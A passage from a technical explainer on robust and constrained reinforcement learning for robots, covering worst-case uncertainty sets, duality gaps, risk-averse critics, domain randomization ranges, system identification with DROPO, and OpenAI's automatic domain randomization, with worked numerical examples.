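The same method was too cautious on one task. When the walker's thigh length varied, both RC and R3C kept the cost far below the limit in both the reference and test simulators. Mankowitz and colleagues warn that the robust versions may find overly conservative solutions. They also tried a softer variant of R3C that averages the reward over the perturbed simulators and uses the worst case only for cost. With D4PG, this variant scored 723 with an overshoot of 0.12, close to the full version, but it tended to perform worse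 when the perturbations became large.

### Physics that may change at every step

Excess caution comes partly from the Bellman operator, which takes the worst dynamics separately at each step, even though the dynamics chosen at different steps may not be consistent with one another.

Suppose a robot walks down a ramp and then turns on the spot, on flooring with the same friction throughout, either low or high. Low friction makes the robot slide on the ramp, which adds 10 to the safety cost, and high friction makes a foot catch during the turn, which also adds 10. There are no other costs. The total is 10 at either friction, so the policy satisfies the worst-case constraint if the limit is 12.

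The worst-case Bellman operator gives a different answer because it works backwards from the end and picks the worst friction separately for the turn and the ramp. High friction is worst for the turn and adds a cost of 10. Low friction is worst for the ramp and adds another 10. The estimated total is therefore 20, and training rejects a policy that is safe at every fixed friction. The cost would reach 20 only if an opponent could change the floor from low to high friction between the ramp and the turn.

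A set of dynamics is a *rectangular uncertainty set* if the opponent can combine any permitted behaviour at one state with any permitted behaviour at another, just as any horizontal coordinate in a rectangle can go with any vertical one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a test for a drawn model, which is that no parameter may affect the transitions out of two different states. Friction affects almost every state of a walking robot, so a family of simulators that differ only in friction fails the test. Applying the Bellman operator to that family amounts to replacing it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

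The enlarged set includes every fixed friction, so its worst cost is never lower than the true worst cost. If the exact estimate for the enlarged set is within budget, the policy is safe at every friction in the range. But the estimate can be much higher than the true worst cost, so the algorithm may reject good policies. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. One possible set of dynamics always sends the system to the first state, and another always sends it to the second. An opponent who alternates between them can hold the reward at zero forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, any fixed choice or fixed mixture of the two gives a total reward of at least about 5.

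Researchers accept rectangularity because it makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. With a rectangular set, the opponent's problem is a Markov decision process whose actions are the possible dynamics, so standard algorithms can solve it. Particular sets can be easier than the general case, even without rectangularity. When only friction varies and it stays fixed throughout each episode, an engineer can run the policy at a few dozen friction values and compare the average costs.

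Rectangularity also affects how much memory helps a controller. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. Only one leads to a reward, and an unknown parameter determines which. If the parameter is fixed, a controller with memory can choose at random once and then always take the rewarded action. With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees an expected return of about 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the best controller without memory. If an opponent can change the parameter before every choice, past outcomes don't help predict the next one, and no controller can guarantee more than 2.4. A robot trained against changing physics therefore has no reason to use its first few steps to work out how slippery the floor is.

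Some physical quantities change during an episode. A warehouse floor may have patches of spilled oil, and a motor weakens as it heats up. A rectangular set is a more reasonable model of the oil patches than of a robot's mass, though it still allows the patches to appear wherever they do the most damage.

### When a single price cannot solve the problem

In an ordinary CMDP, a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ reduces to standard reinforcement learning with reward $r-\lambda c$. This reduction fails when both reward and cost are worst-case values, because the two can come from different parameters, in which case no single simulator produces the quantity that the algorithm has to maximize. For example, a heavy load may slow a robot the most, while a slippery floor causes most of the steps that incur a cost.

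The worst parameter also changes with the policy. Once training has made the robot safe on the slipperiest floor, another floor may become the least safe. According to Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, a 2020 method by Russel and Petrik put worst-case values into the usual formula for improving a policy, and Wang and colleagues criticized it in 2022 for ignoring that the worst parameter depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues proposed a primal-dual method instead, but assumed *strong duality*, which means that the best value of the constrained problem equals the value of its *dual*. In the dual, the algorithm maximizes the penalized objective and then chooses the penalty weight that makes this maximum as small as possible. Ma and colleagues proved that strong duality can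 fail in robust constrained problems.

The counterexample has two states, which can stand for a robot's workstation and its charging dock. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the workstation and nothing at the dock, but it must spend a minimum amount of discounted time at the dock. At the workstation, it can stay or try to reach the dock. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step at the dock the robot always returns. A policy is a single number $x$, the probability of making an attempt. Reward is lowest when attempts succeed 75% of the time, because the robot then loses the most working time, while charging time is lowest when they succeed 25% of the time.

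With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required charging time of 1/9, the best policy has $x=8/17$, or about 0.47, and a worst-case reward of 1.70. Suppose an algorithm adds a bonus for charging time to the reward and adjusts the bonus rate. The best policy is then never to attempt docking if the rate is below about 2.45, and always to attempt it if the rate is higher. At the switching point these two policies tie, and the policy with $x=8/17$ scores lower than both. If the algorithm fully re-optimized the policy at each rate, it would jump between never and always attempting to dock, without settling at 0.47.

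The dual value is 1.73, so the gap is about 0.03. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a required charging time of 1, and no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. At a requirement the robot can meet, the gap is small but still positive, which is enough for their theorem.

Ma and colleagues also caution that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the right answer when there is a gap. Whether there is a gap may also depend on which policies are allowed, and they mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds for a different class of policies. In the docking example, a robot could toss a coin before each episode to decide whether it will always or never attempt to dock. Its worst-case expected reward would be 1.73, and its expected charging time would meet the requirement. But few owners would accept a robot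 that does not charge at all in half of its episodes.

### Methods without a price

*Epigraph* methods turn the reward into a second constraint. The algorithm sets a target $b$ for the worst-case reward and looks for a policy that reaches it within the budget. For each policy, it considers the larger of two shortfalls:

$$\Delta_b(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,b-\min_{\xi\in\Xi}J_\xi(\pi),\;\; \max_{\xi\in\Xi}C_\xi(\pi)-d\,\Big\}.$$

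If $\Delta_b(\pi)$ is zero or less, the policy reaches the target and keeps to the budget. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) combines two searches. For a given target, an inner search adjusts the policy to make $\Delta_b$ as small as possible. An outer bisection search then raises the target if the inner search got $\Delta_b$ to zero or less, and lowers it otherwise. In the docking example, which has a required minimum instead of a budget, a search between 1 and 2 would find that 1.5 is possible, 1.75 is not and 1.625 is, and would close in on 1.70. The method doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between reward and cost, so the duality gap doesn't affect it. However, it has to run a new policy search for every target.

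Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, *rectified robust policy optimization* (RRPO), avoids the outer search. It builds on Xu and colleagues' CRPO, which takes a step to lower cost when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and a step to raise reward otherwise. RRPO chooses between these steps using worst-case values, and it records the rewards of policies within the budget.

1. If the worst-case cost is over budget by more than a small tolerance, take a step to lower it.
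2. If the cost is acceptable but the worst-case reward is clearly below the recorded level, take a step to raise it.
3. If both are acceptable, save the policy and update the recorded level.

According to Ma and colleagues, the epigraph method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while RRPO needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many iterations with the epigraph method and 4 times as many with RRPO. Each RRPO iteration also has to estimate the worst-case values, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for one common type of uncertainty set, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples.

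RRPO's faster rate comes with a weaker guarantee. Its error stops shrinking at a level proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, meaning the largest difference between the next-state probabilities of any two members. The theorem also allows the policy to exceed the budget by an amount that includes a similar term. With a wide randomization range, this term could be larger than the budget, so the safety guarantee weakens as uncertainty grows. Ma and colleagues left the term out of an earlier version and added it after a discussion on the review site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof. They also note that a non-robust algorithm, such as CRPO, should satisfy a bound of the same form.

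The theory therefore gives no reason to expect RRPO to be safer than CRPO, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Ma and colleagues ran both in a grid world of 24 cells and on a standard task in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. In the grid world, a short route to the goal can break the safety limit when the floor is slippery, while a longer route stays safe. They report that RRPO remained safe under the uncertain dynamics and that CRPO could violate the worst-case constraint. Both problems are very small compared with controlling a walking robot, where even estimating the worst-case value well is hard.

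### Giving more weight to worse models

The methods so far let a single worst case determine each cost estimate. Queeney and Benosman's *risk-averse model uncertainty*, or RAMU, instead considers several possible next states and gives the worst of them the most weight, but not all of it. RAMU needs only one training simulator, because it creates the possible next states from recorded data.

1. Take a recorded transition, in which action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$ at cost $c$.
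2. Make five altered versions of the next state. Each one multiplies every component of the movement from $s$ to $s'$ by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. For each altered next state, add the step's cost to the critic's discounted prediction of the cost to come. This gives five possible targets for the critic.
4. Sort the targets from highest to lowest.
5. Multiply them by fixed weights that decrease down the list, and add up the results.
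6. Train the critic to predict this weighted average.

For reward, the sorting runs from lowest to highest, so that the weights again favour the bad outcomes.

The weights come from a function $g$ that rises from 0 to 1. With $n$ targets, the weight of the $i$-th is

$$w_i=g\Big(\frac{i}{n}\Big)-g\Big(\frac{i-1}{n}\Big),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. This choice of $g$ is the Wang transform, which originated in insurance pricing. At $\eta=0$, all the weights are equal. At $\eta=0.75$, the value that Queeney and Benosman used, the five weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the sorted cost targets are 30, 22, 20, 18 and 10, their plain average is 20 and their maximum is 30, while RAMU's weighted average is 24.3.

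Queeney and Benosman prove that this procedure solves a *distributionally robust* problem, in which the opponent chooses the probabilities of the models instead of a single model. As with the tail constraint, the weighted average is the highest expected cost an opponent could produce by reweighting the original distribution within limits. Sorting the targets gives this value directly, so the algorithm doesn't need to train an opponent or search for the worst distribution.

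The theorem covers an opponent who can choose new probabilities at every state and action, so this set is rectangular too. Suppose low and high friction are equally likely in the ramp-and-turn example. With $\eta=0.75$, the worse of two equally likely outcomes has a weight of 0.77, so each of the two steps contributes 7.7 to the estimate. The total is 15.5, which is below the full worst case of 20 but over the budget of 12, so RAMU would also reject a policy that costs 10 at either friction.

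Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five tasks from the Real-World RL suite, with a limit of 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. After training in one simulator, they varied a physical parameter, such as the pole's length, which ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 around a training value of 1. RAMU stayed within the limit in 80% of the tests, compared with 51% for standard constrained training and 76% for domain randomization over the parameter that varied in the tests. RAMU averaged about half as many unsafe steps as standard training, and its average reward was 8% higher. Training with a learned adversary that sometimes took over the robot's actions to cause more unsafe steps gave a similar result to RAMU, staying within the limit in 82% of the tests.

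Much of the improvement came from considering altered next states, even without weighting them cautiously. When Queeney and Benosman gave all five targets equal weight, the policies stayed within the budget in 74% of tests. The cautious weights raised this to 80%, which still left a fifth of tests over budget. They also reduced the average cost from 67% to 51% of that of standard training. Widening the random changes to the next state made policies safer but lowered their reward.

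### Ranking whole episodes

If a simulator has adjustable parameters, the algorithm can avoid rectangularity by holding each parameter value fixed for a whole episode and comparing complete episodes instead of single steps. Queeney and colleagues cite the 2017 paper by Rajeswaran and colleagues that introduced EPOpt among the works that focus on the worst training environments over a range of simulator parameters.

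To train a policy to meet the tail constraint on cost, an algorithm could draw many values of $\xi$, run several episodes at each, and compute the average cost for each value. It would then select the fraction $\beta$ of values with the highest average cost. The mean of those averages estimates the CVaR, and the algorithm can compare it with the budget to adjust the multiplier. The policy update would use every episode to raise reward, but only the episodes from the selected values to lower cost.

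In the five-floor example with $\beta=0.4$, this procedure selects the two slipperiest floors, whose average cost is 52.5. That is 27.5 over budget, so a step size of 0.01 raises the multiplier by 0.275. Constraining the average over all five floors would leave the multiplier unchanged, while constraining only the worst floor would raise it by 0.6. In the ramp-and-turn example, the cost is 10 at both frictions, so the estimate is 10 for any $\beta$. This is within the budget of 12, so the policy satisfies the training constraint.

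The main drawback is that the cost estimate uses only a small share of the data. Josifovski and colleagues used 64 parallel episodes per update for their robot arm. If each episode had its own parameter value, the worst tenth would contain only about six episodes, and some of those might be unlucky runs at harmless values. A simulator that runs 4,096 copies of a robot could test 256 values with 16 episodes each, leaving about 26 values in the worst tenth. Even then, selecting the highest averages favours values whose costs came out high by chance. The estimate therefore tends to exceed the true tail average, and the policy becomes somewhat more cautious than the constraint requires.

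## Choosing which parameters to randomize and how widely

The training methods described so far take the randomization range as given. If an engineer sets the range too narrowly, the real system may lie outside it, and a policy that meets the budget throughout the range may still exceed the budget on the real robot. A wider range makes this less likely, but fewer policies can meet the budget everywhere in it, and at some width none can.

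### How much variation one policy can handle

A system with a single state makes the trade-off exact. Suppose $x$ is how far a balancing robot leans, $u$ is the motor command, and $b$ is the unknown strength of the motor. At each step the lean becomes

$$x' = 1.5x + bu.$$

Without the motor, the lean grows by half at every step. The policy is a single gain $k$, which sets the command to $u=-kx$, so that $x'=(1.5-bk)\,x$. The lean shrinks to zero if $1.5-bk$ is between $-1$ and $1$, so $bk$ must be between 0.5 and 2.5. Below 0.5 the correction is too weak to stop the fall, and above 2.5 each correction overshoots by more than the last.

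Stability can stand in for a safety budget here, because an unstable lean eventually exceeds any limit. If the motor strength ranges from $b_{\min}$ to $b_{\max}$, the gain has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.5}{b_{\min}}<k<\frac{2.5}{b_{\max}}.$$

An actual budget is stricter. Suppose each step costs $x^2$ and the robot starts at $x=1$. The total cost, including 1 for the starting state, is then $1/(1-(1.5-bk)^2)$. A budget of 4/3 requires $bk$ to be between 1 and 2.

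| Range of $b$ | Gains that stabilize every system | Gains within a budget of 4/3 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.625 to 2.08 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.25 | none |
| 0.4 to 2.4 | none | none |

A single gain can stabilize every motor in the range only if the strongest is less than five times as strong as the weakest. With the budget of 4/3, the strongest can be at most twice as strong as the weakest. These limits apply to the ratio of the strengths, not the difference. Any gain between 0.5 and 0.71 stabilizes the whole range from 1 to 3.5, but no gain stabilizes the narrower range from 0.4 to 2.4, because its ratio is 6. The stability limit also depends on how unstable the robot is. It would fall from 5 to 3 if the lean doubled at each step instead of growing by half, and rise to 21 if the lean grew by a tenth.

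When no gain works across the whole range, a designer can use a chance constraint, which allows a small probability of failure. For motor strengths from 0.4 to 2.4, a gain of about 1.04 fails only below 0.48, which is 4% of the range. With uniform sampling, this gain would satisfy a constraint that tolerates 5% failure, but a robot with a motor strength below 0.48 would still fall over every time.

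Each additional uncertain parameter narrows the range that a single gain can tolerate in the others. Suppose the growth factor is also uncertain, between 1.3 and 1.7. The gain now has to stop the fastest fall with the weakest motor and avoid overshooting on the slowest fall with the strongest motor. The largest workable ratio between the strongest and weakest motors drops from 5 to about 3.3, so no single gain works for the whole range from 0.5 to 2, which has a ratio of 4.

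However, those two combinations may not exist in reality, because a lighter machine may both fall faster and respond more strongly to its motor. If the growth factor rises steadily from 1.3 to 1.7 as $b$ rises from 0.5 to 2, any gain between 0.6 and 1.35 works, a wider range than a fixed growth factor of 1.5 allows. Drawing each parameter independently can therefore make a solvable problem impossible to solve.

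### Assuming that a common policy exists

Control theorists have studied this question for *linear-quadratic* problems, which have linear dynamics, like the leaning robot's, and an objective quadratic in the state and command. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) assume *simultaneous stabilizability*, meaning that at least one gain stabilizes every system in the range. They note that this can hold if the systems are similar enough. In the robot example, the assumption holds for motor strengths from 0.5 to 2 but not for 0.4 to 2.4.

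Their algorithm improves the average cost over a finite sample of systems, taking steps small enough to keep every sampled system stable. They prove that such a step always exists if the current gain stabilizes the whole sample. However, the guarantee covers only the sample, not the range it came from. If every draw from the range 0.4 to 2.4 fell between 0.5 and 2.3, a gain of 1.05 would stabilize them all but fail at both ends of the range.

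Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, instead draw new systems at every update. They prove that this converges to the best gain if training starts from a gain that stabilizes every system in the range. Their proof also requires the range to be extremely narrow. For the leaning robot with $b$ near 1, and with both cost weights and the noise variance set to 1, their formula allows a range about 0.00000003 wide, while the exact calculation allows 0.5 to 2. The formula is only a sufficient condition for the proof, so it doesn't help an engineer choose a range.

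Linear-quadratic theory has one advantage over budgets that count steps with a safety cost. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average cost is infinite if the gain leaves any positive share of the systems unstable, so low costs on the other systems cannot offset the failures. Under a step-counting budget, a walking robot in a 1,000-step episode can have at most 1,000 such steps, so a rare disaster has a limited effect on the average.

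Fujinami and colleagues' algorithm handles those infinite costs by leaving a system out of the update whenever the current gain fails to stabilize it. If no single gain stabilizes every system in the range, training would continue without any direct signal from the systems left out. An engineer using such a method needs to check how many systems it still leaves out when training ends.

### Policies that work out the parameter as they act

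The limits above apply to a fixed gain. A controller that stores its last command can do better, because it can infer the motor strength from the robot's response. Without noise, it can calculate $b=(x'-1.5x)/u$ after a single step and then switch to a gain of $1.5/b$, which brings the lean to zero on the next step. This works for any range of positive motor strengths, including 0.4 to 2.4.

Chen and colleagues use a strategy of this kind in their proofs. Their policy first visits the states and takes the actions that best distinguish the candidate simulators, rules out the unlikely ones, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. They prove that when some simulators are too similar to tell apart, the total loss of reward grows roughly with the square root of the episode length, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. A policy without memory cannot achieve this in the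 worst case.

Memory removes the limit that stability places on the range of motor strengths, but it helps much less with a tight cost budget, because the controller has to choose its first command before it has any evidence. With the example's budget of 4/3, the starting state uses 1, so the next state can add at most 1/3 even if the controller then works perfectly. The lean after the first step can therefore be at most 0.58 in either direction. One command can keep the lean within that range for every motor only if the strongest motor is at most about 2.25 times as strong as the weakest, compared with 2 times for a fixed gain.

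Real sensors are noisy, so identifying a parameter usually takes more than one step. The most informative actions can also be the riskiest. For example, a robot may learn little about a floor's friction until it pushes hard enough to slip. Chen and colleagues' policy can take such actions without penalty because their theory does not count safety violations.

Their result for continuous ranges also gives a reason not to widen every range just in case. The main term of the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. If an engineer doubles the ranges of six parameters and samples uniformly, that probability falls by a factor of 64, and the main term grows by the same factor.

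### A cost bound that depends on the estimate

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings*, derive a similar bound for cost. In their method, a neural network called an encoder takes recent transitions, including their rewards and costs, and summarizes the environment as a short list of numbers, $z$, which the policy receives along with the robot's state. Training shapes $z$ to help predict future reward and cost rather than to represent friction or mass directly, so two friction values that lead to the same reward and cost can have the same $z$.

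After $N$ transitions on the real system, the bound is

$$C_{\xi^\star}(\pi)\;\le\; d+L\,e_N,$$

where $e_N$ is the expected distance between the estimated $z$ and the correct one, and $L$ limits how fast the expected cost can change with $z$. If $L$ is 40 and the error is 0.5, a policy with a budget of 25 could cost as much as 45. Once the error has fallen to 0.1, the bound is 29.

The bound relies on the coverage assumption and assumes that the policy stays within budget when it has the correct $z$. Han and Feng add an explicit penalty for not yet knowing $z$.

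To offset this, they make the policy more cautious at first. Their critic predicts a distribution of future costs, and early in deployment the policy uses only the upper part of it. As real data accumulate, the policy uses more of the distribution and becomes less cautious. Han and Feng prove that a sufficient level of caution exists once the robot has collected some minimum number of transitions. The theorem doesn't cover the steps before that, when the estimate is worst. They also set the schedule for reducing caution by measuring the estimation error, the effect of caution and $L$ in simulation, so an error in those measurements could make the real robot less cautious too soon.

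Han and Feng tested their method on a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 10, using 64 new simulated environments at several distances from the training distribution. Their policy had an average cost of 8.9. Ordinary domain randomization kept the cost at 9.6 in training, but it rose to 35.9 in the new environments. Their policy also earned less reward, 50 compared with 83 for ordinary randomization. When they removed the cautious start, the cost began above the limit and fell only as the robot collected data. They have not yet shown these results on hardware.

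### Ranges from measurement

For some parameters, such as the mass of a robot's body, a datasheet or direct measurement gives a value and a tolerance. Friction is harder to specify because it depends on the floor as well as the foot, and damping changes as parts wear. Without a known tolerance, engineers often vary a parameter by a round percentage. For a test bench that reproduces a car's powertrain, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* varies two masses, three damping coefficients and the play between moving parts by 50% in either direction. The researchers expected ageing to have changed the bench's damping from its nominal value, but found the difference hard to quantify.

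*System identification* estimates the parameters from data instead of guessing them. An engineer records the real system's motion and looks for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces it. This usually gives a single best estimate, and training only on that estimate can be dangerous even if it is nearly right. In an example from Fujinami and colleagues, the real system's state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, but the estimate is 1.01. If the control objective heavily penalizes large commands, the best gain for the estimated system is 0.0424. With that gain, the real system's state still grows by a factor of 1.0076 at each step, so the controller fails. A gain designed for the largest growth factor in a range between 0.3 and 1.8 stabilizes every system in that range.

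The data can also indicate how wide the range should be. From $N$ experiments, Fujinami and colleagues compute an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the $n$ unknown parameters and a matrix $\hat F$ that measures how much information each experiment gives about them. They then sample uniformly from

$$\Big\{\theta:\;(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}\big(N\hat F\big)(\theta-\hat\theta)\;\le\;16\big(n+\log(2/\delta)\big)\Big\}.$$

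This region is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions that the data constrain least. If the model has the right form and there are enough experiments, the region contains the real system with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the coverage assumption fails with probability at most $\delta$.

Their main theorem is that domain randomization over this region produces a controller whose extra cost, compared with the best controller for the real system, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. The width of the region shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, and near the best controller the extra cost rises with the square of the error, so the cost added by randomization also shrinks like $1/N$.

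A distribution with no spread would give a smaller bound, so the theorem doesn't prove that randomizing beats relying on the estimate alone. It shows how widely an engineer can randomize without losing the best rate when data are plentiful. In experiments on a system with three state variables, domain randomization stabilized the system with less data than the single-estimate method needed, but Fujinami and colleagues could not prove this advantage. They could not rule out that a controller trained on a wide range does well on average but very badly near the real system, the same weakness an average cost constraint has.

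Under their formula, more data can make the leaning robot problem solvable. Suppose the estimate of $b$ is 1, with a standard error of 0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The formula gives a range of about 8.7 standard errors on either side, from 0.13 to 1.87, and no fixed gain stabilizes the robot across all of it. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and narrow the range to between 0.57 and 1.43, where any gain from 0.88 to 1.74 works. The formula's range is wide because the proof uses a large constant. A textbook 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors would run from 0.8 to 1.2 with the original data, and the same gains would work there.

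### Fitting a distribution to recorded motion

*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) fits both the centre and the spread of a randomization distribution to recordings of the real system. It needs no further access to the hardware once the recordings are made.

1. Record real motion, either by running a policy known to be safe or by guiding the robot by hand. The motion has to involve the parameters of interest, since an object that never moves gives no information about its friction.
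2. Guess a mean and a standard deviation for each simulator parameter.
3. Draw a number of parameter settings from this distribution.
4. Place the simulator in a recorded state, replay the real commands for one or more steps under each setting, and note the resulting states. Repeat this for every recorded state.
5. For each recorded state, calculate the mean $\bar s$ and covariance of the simulated results. Add a constant $\epsilon$ to each variance to allow for sensor noise, which gives a matrix $\Sigma$.
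6. Score how well this predicts the real next state $s$, and add up the scores over all the recordings:

$$-\tfrac12\Big(\log\det\Sigma+(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)\Big).$$

7. Change the means and standard deviations to raise the total score, and return to step 3 until it stops improving.
8. Train the policy on the fitted distribution, cut off at two standard deviations from the mean.

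DROPO's scoring rule keeps the distribution from collapsing to a point. Suppose a robot pushes a box twice in the same way, and the box slides 10 cm the first time and 14 cm the second. The best score comes from a mean of 12 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. A prediction of exactly 12 cm scores very badly because it makes both real results almost impossible. Minimizing the average squared error would instead give the friction that produces 12 cm, with no spread, because any spread adds error.

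The constant $\epsilon$ sets how much of that spread DROPO attributes to friction. If it is zero, friction accounts for the full variance of 4 cm². If it is 3, friction accounts for only 1 cm², and if it is 4 or more, DROPO attributes everything to noise and the friction range shrinks to a point. Tiboni and colleagues suggest raising $\epsilon$ until the average simulated motion stops getting closer to the recordings. They call a higher value conservative because it makes the fit more stable, but for a safety budget it is less cautious because it narrows the friction range.

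A narrow fitted range also doesn't mean that the data determine the parameter accurately. In one simulated test, a robot pushed a box mainly forwards, and DROPO had to recover a sideways friction with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. It estimated a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the training range of about 0.54 to 0.67 excluded the true mean. The recordings contained little sideways motion, and changes in other parameters could explain that motion. Fujinami and colleagues' region would widen for such a parameter because it measures uncertainty about the parameter's value, whereas DROPO's spread measures how much the parameter has to vary to explain the recordings.

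In a hardware test, a Franka Panda arm pushed a box weighted with steel bolts on one side, and DROPO fitted five parameters to a single recording of about 13 seconds. The resulting policies brought the box as close as 2 cm to the target and consistently did better than policies from other fitting methods or from randomly chosen uniform ranges. But DROPO's fitted box mass was 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of 0.13 grams, while DROID, an earlier method based on squared error, estimated 0.826 kg from the same recording. Given that disagreement, a range of a quarter of a gram on either side of DROPO's estimate is not credible, and DROPO's success here came mostly from a better single estimate.

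When one simulator parameter is fixed at a wrong value, DROPO can compensate by widening the ranges of the others. Tiboni and colleagues made the torso of a simulated one-legged hopper 1 kg too light and let DROPO fit distributions for only the three remaining masses. The fitted distributions were broad, and the trained policies hopped almost as well on the correct model as policies trained there. However, the fitted range for one of these masses, 2.77 to 3.59 kg, excluded its true value of 2.71 kg. The correct model was therefore outside the training range, so a policy that met a safety constraint throughout that range would not have been guaranteed to meet it on the correct model.

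Fitting does not determine which parameters to vary. Tiboni and colleagues chose theirs by hand, using knowledge of each task, and the largest set had 18 parameters. They warn that varying everything takes more computation and can produce physically impossible combinations that make the simulator unstable. For a safety budget, a sensible starting point is the parameters that most affect the safety cost, even if they hardly affect reward. Other methods adjust the ranges during training.

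### Evidence on width and placement

A range that is too narrow can produce worse policies than a roughly guessed one. In a simulated version of the box-pushing task, policies trained on randomly chosen uniform ranges did better than policies trained on DROID's point estimates. But wide ranges can also reduce performance. In the hopper test, BayesSim, another fitting method, produced wide distributions, with standard deviations of about 1.5 kg for masses of 3 to 5 kg. Its policies coped with the incorrect torso mass but moved forward more slowly than DROPO's.

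An older experiment shows that the position of a range matters too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the Half-Cheetah, while varying its torso mass and setting friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value. Tested over those same ranges, the policy earned an average reward of 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomization. The randomized policy ran well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. When they moved the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust of the methods they compared.

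The better range was slightly wider, measured by the difference between its ends, so excess width can't explain the failure. But the ratio between its ends was 3 instead of 9, which would make it the easier range if friction acted like the motor strength in the leaning robot. Vinitsky and colleagues blame optimization difficulties and the average objective, which let the policy favour part of the range. Their policies had no memory, so they could not identify the friction and adapt. Randomization raised the average reward on two other simulated robots, by 125% for a hopper and 6% for a four-legged robot.

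*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* provides the most recent hardware evidence. It compares a policy trained only with domain randomization, a conventional controller designed for the nominal parameters, and the conventional controller corrected by a learned policy. The table gives the tracking error, which measures how far the system strays from the desired motion.

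| Test | Randomized policy alone | Conventional controller | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 random settings | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, all extreme combinations | 1.48 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| Test bench, nominal play of 5 mm | 0.400 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| Test bench, play of 7.5 mm | 0.546 | 0.369 | 0.361 |

In simulation, the policy trained with randomization beat the conventional controller at the edges of the range but did worse at typical settings. In both bench tests it did worse than the controller, even when the play between the parts was at the upper end of the training range. Combining the policy with the controller worked better on the bench than using either alone, which suggests that a wide range is easier to handle when the policy only has to learn corrections.

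The researchers attribute the randomized policy's poor results partly to ranges that were too broad for it to learn to compensate for each effect. However, they tested only one width, and they also suspect the bench had actuator friction and spring behaviour that the simulator lacked. Narrower ranges might have improved tracking, but they would not have added those effects to the simulator.

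## Letting the training process set the ranges

An engineer can start with a narrow randomization range and let the algorithm widen it as the policy improves, instead of fixing the range in advance. This saves much of the hand-tuning. It also makes learning easier, because the policy trains on difficult physics only after it can handle easier physics. Every such scheme needs a *gate*, a test that determines when the range can grow. The best-known gates test how well the policy performs its task, not whether it satisfies safety constraints.

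### Moving one edge at a time

OpenAI introduced *automatic domain randomization*, or ADR, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each physical parameter starts at a single value, calibrated on the real robot. As OpenAI explains with the example of cube size, training begins with one size and gradually adds smaller and larger cubes. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parameter at random, and pick the lower or upper edge of its range with equal probability.
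2. Set that parameter to its edge and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and add its number of successes, such as completed turns of the cube, to a list kept for that edge.
4. Once the list is long enough, average it and empty it.
5. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the edge outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the edge inward by the same step. Otherwise leave the edge where it is.

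Between these tests, the policy trains on ordinary episodes with every parameter drawn from its range.

OpenAI compared ADR with manually chosen ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one orientation after another. A policy could score at most 50 successes in a row.

| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
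| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The results on the real hand come from only 10 trials per policy, but the differences are large. The policy with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better than its ADR counterpart in simulation but far worse on the hardware. OpenAI's explanation is that the hardware had changed since engineers tuned those ranges, and that ADR's ranges were broad enough to cover the change.

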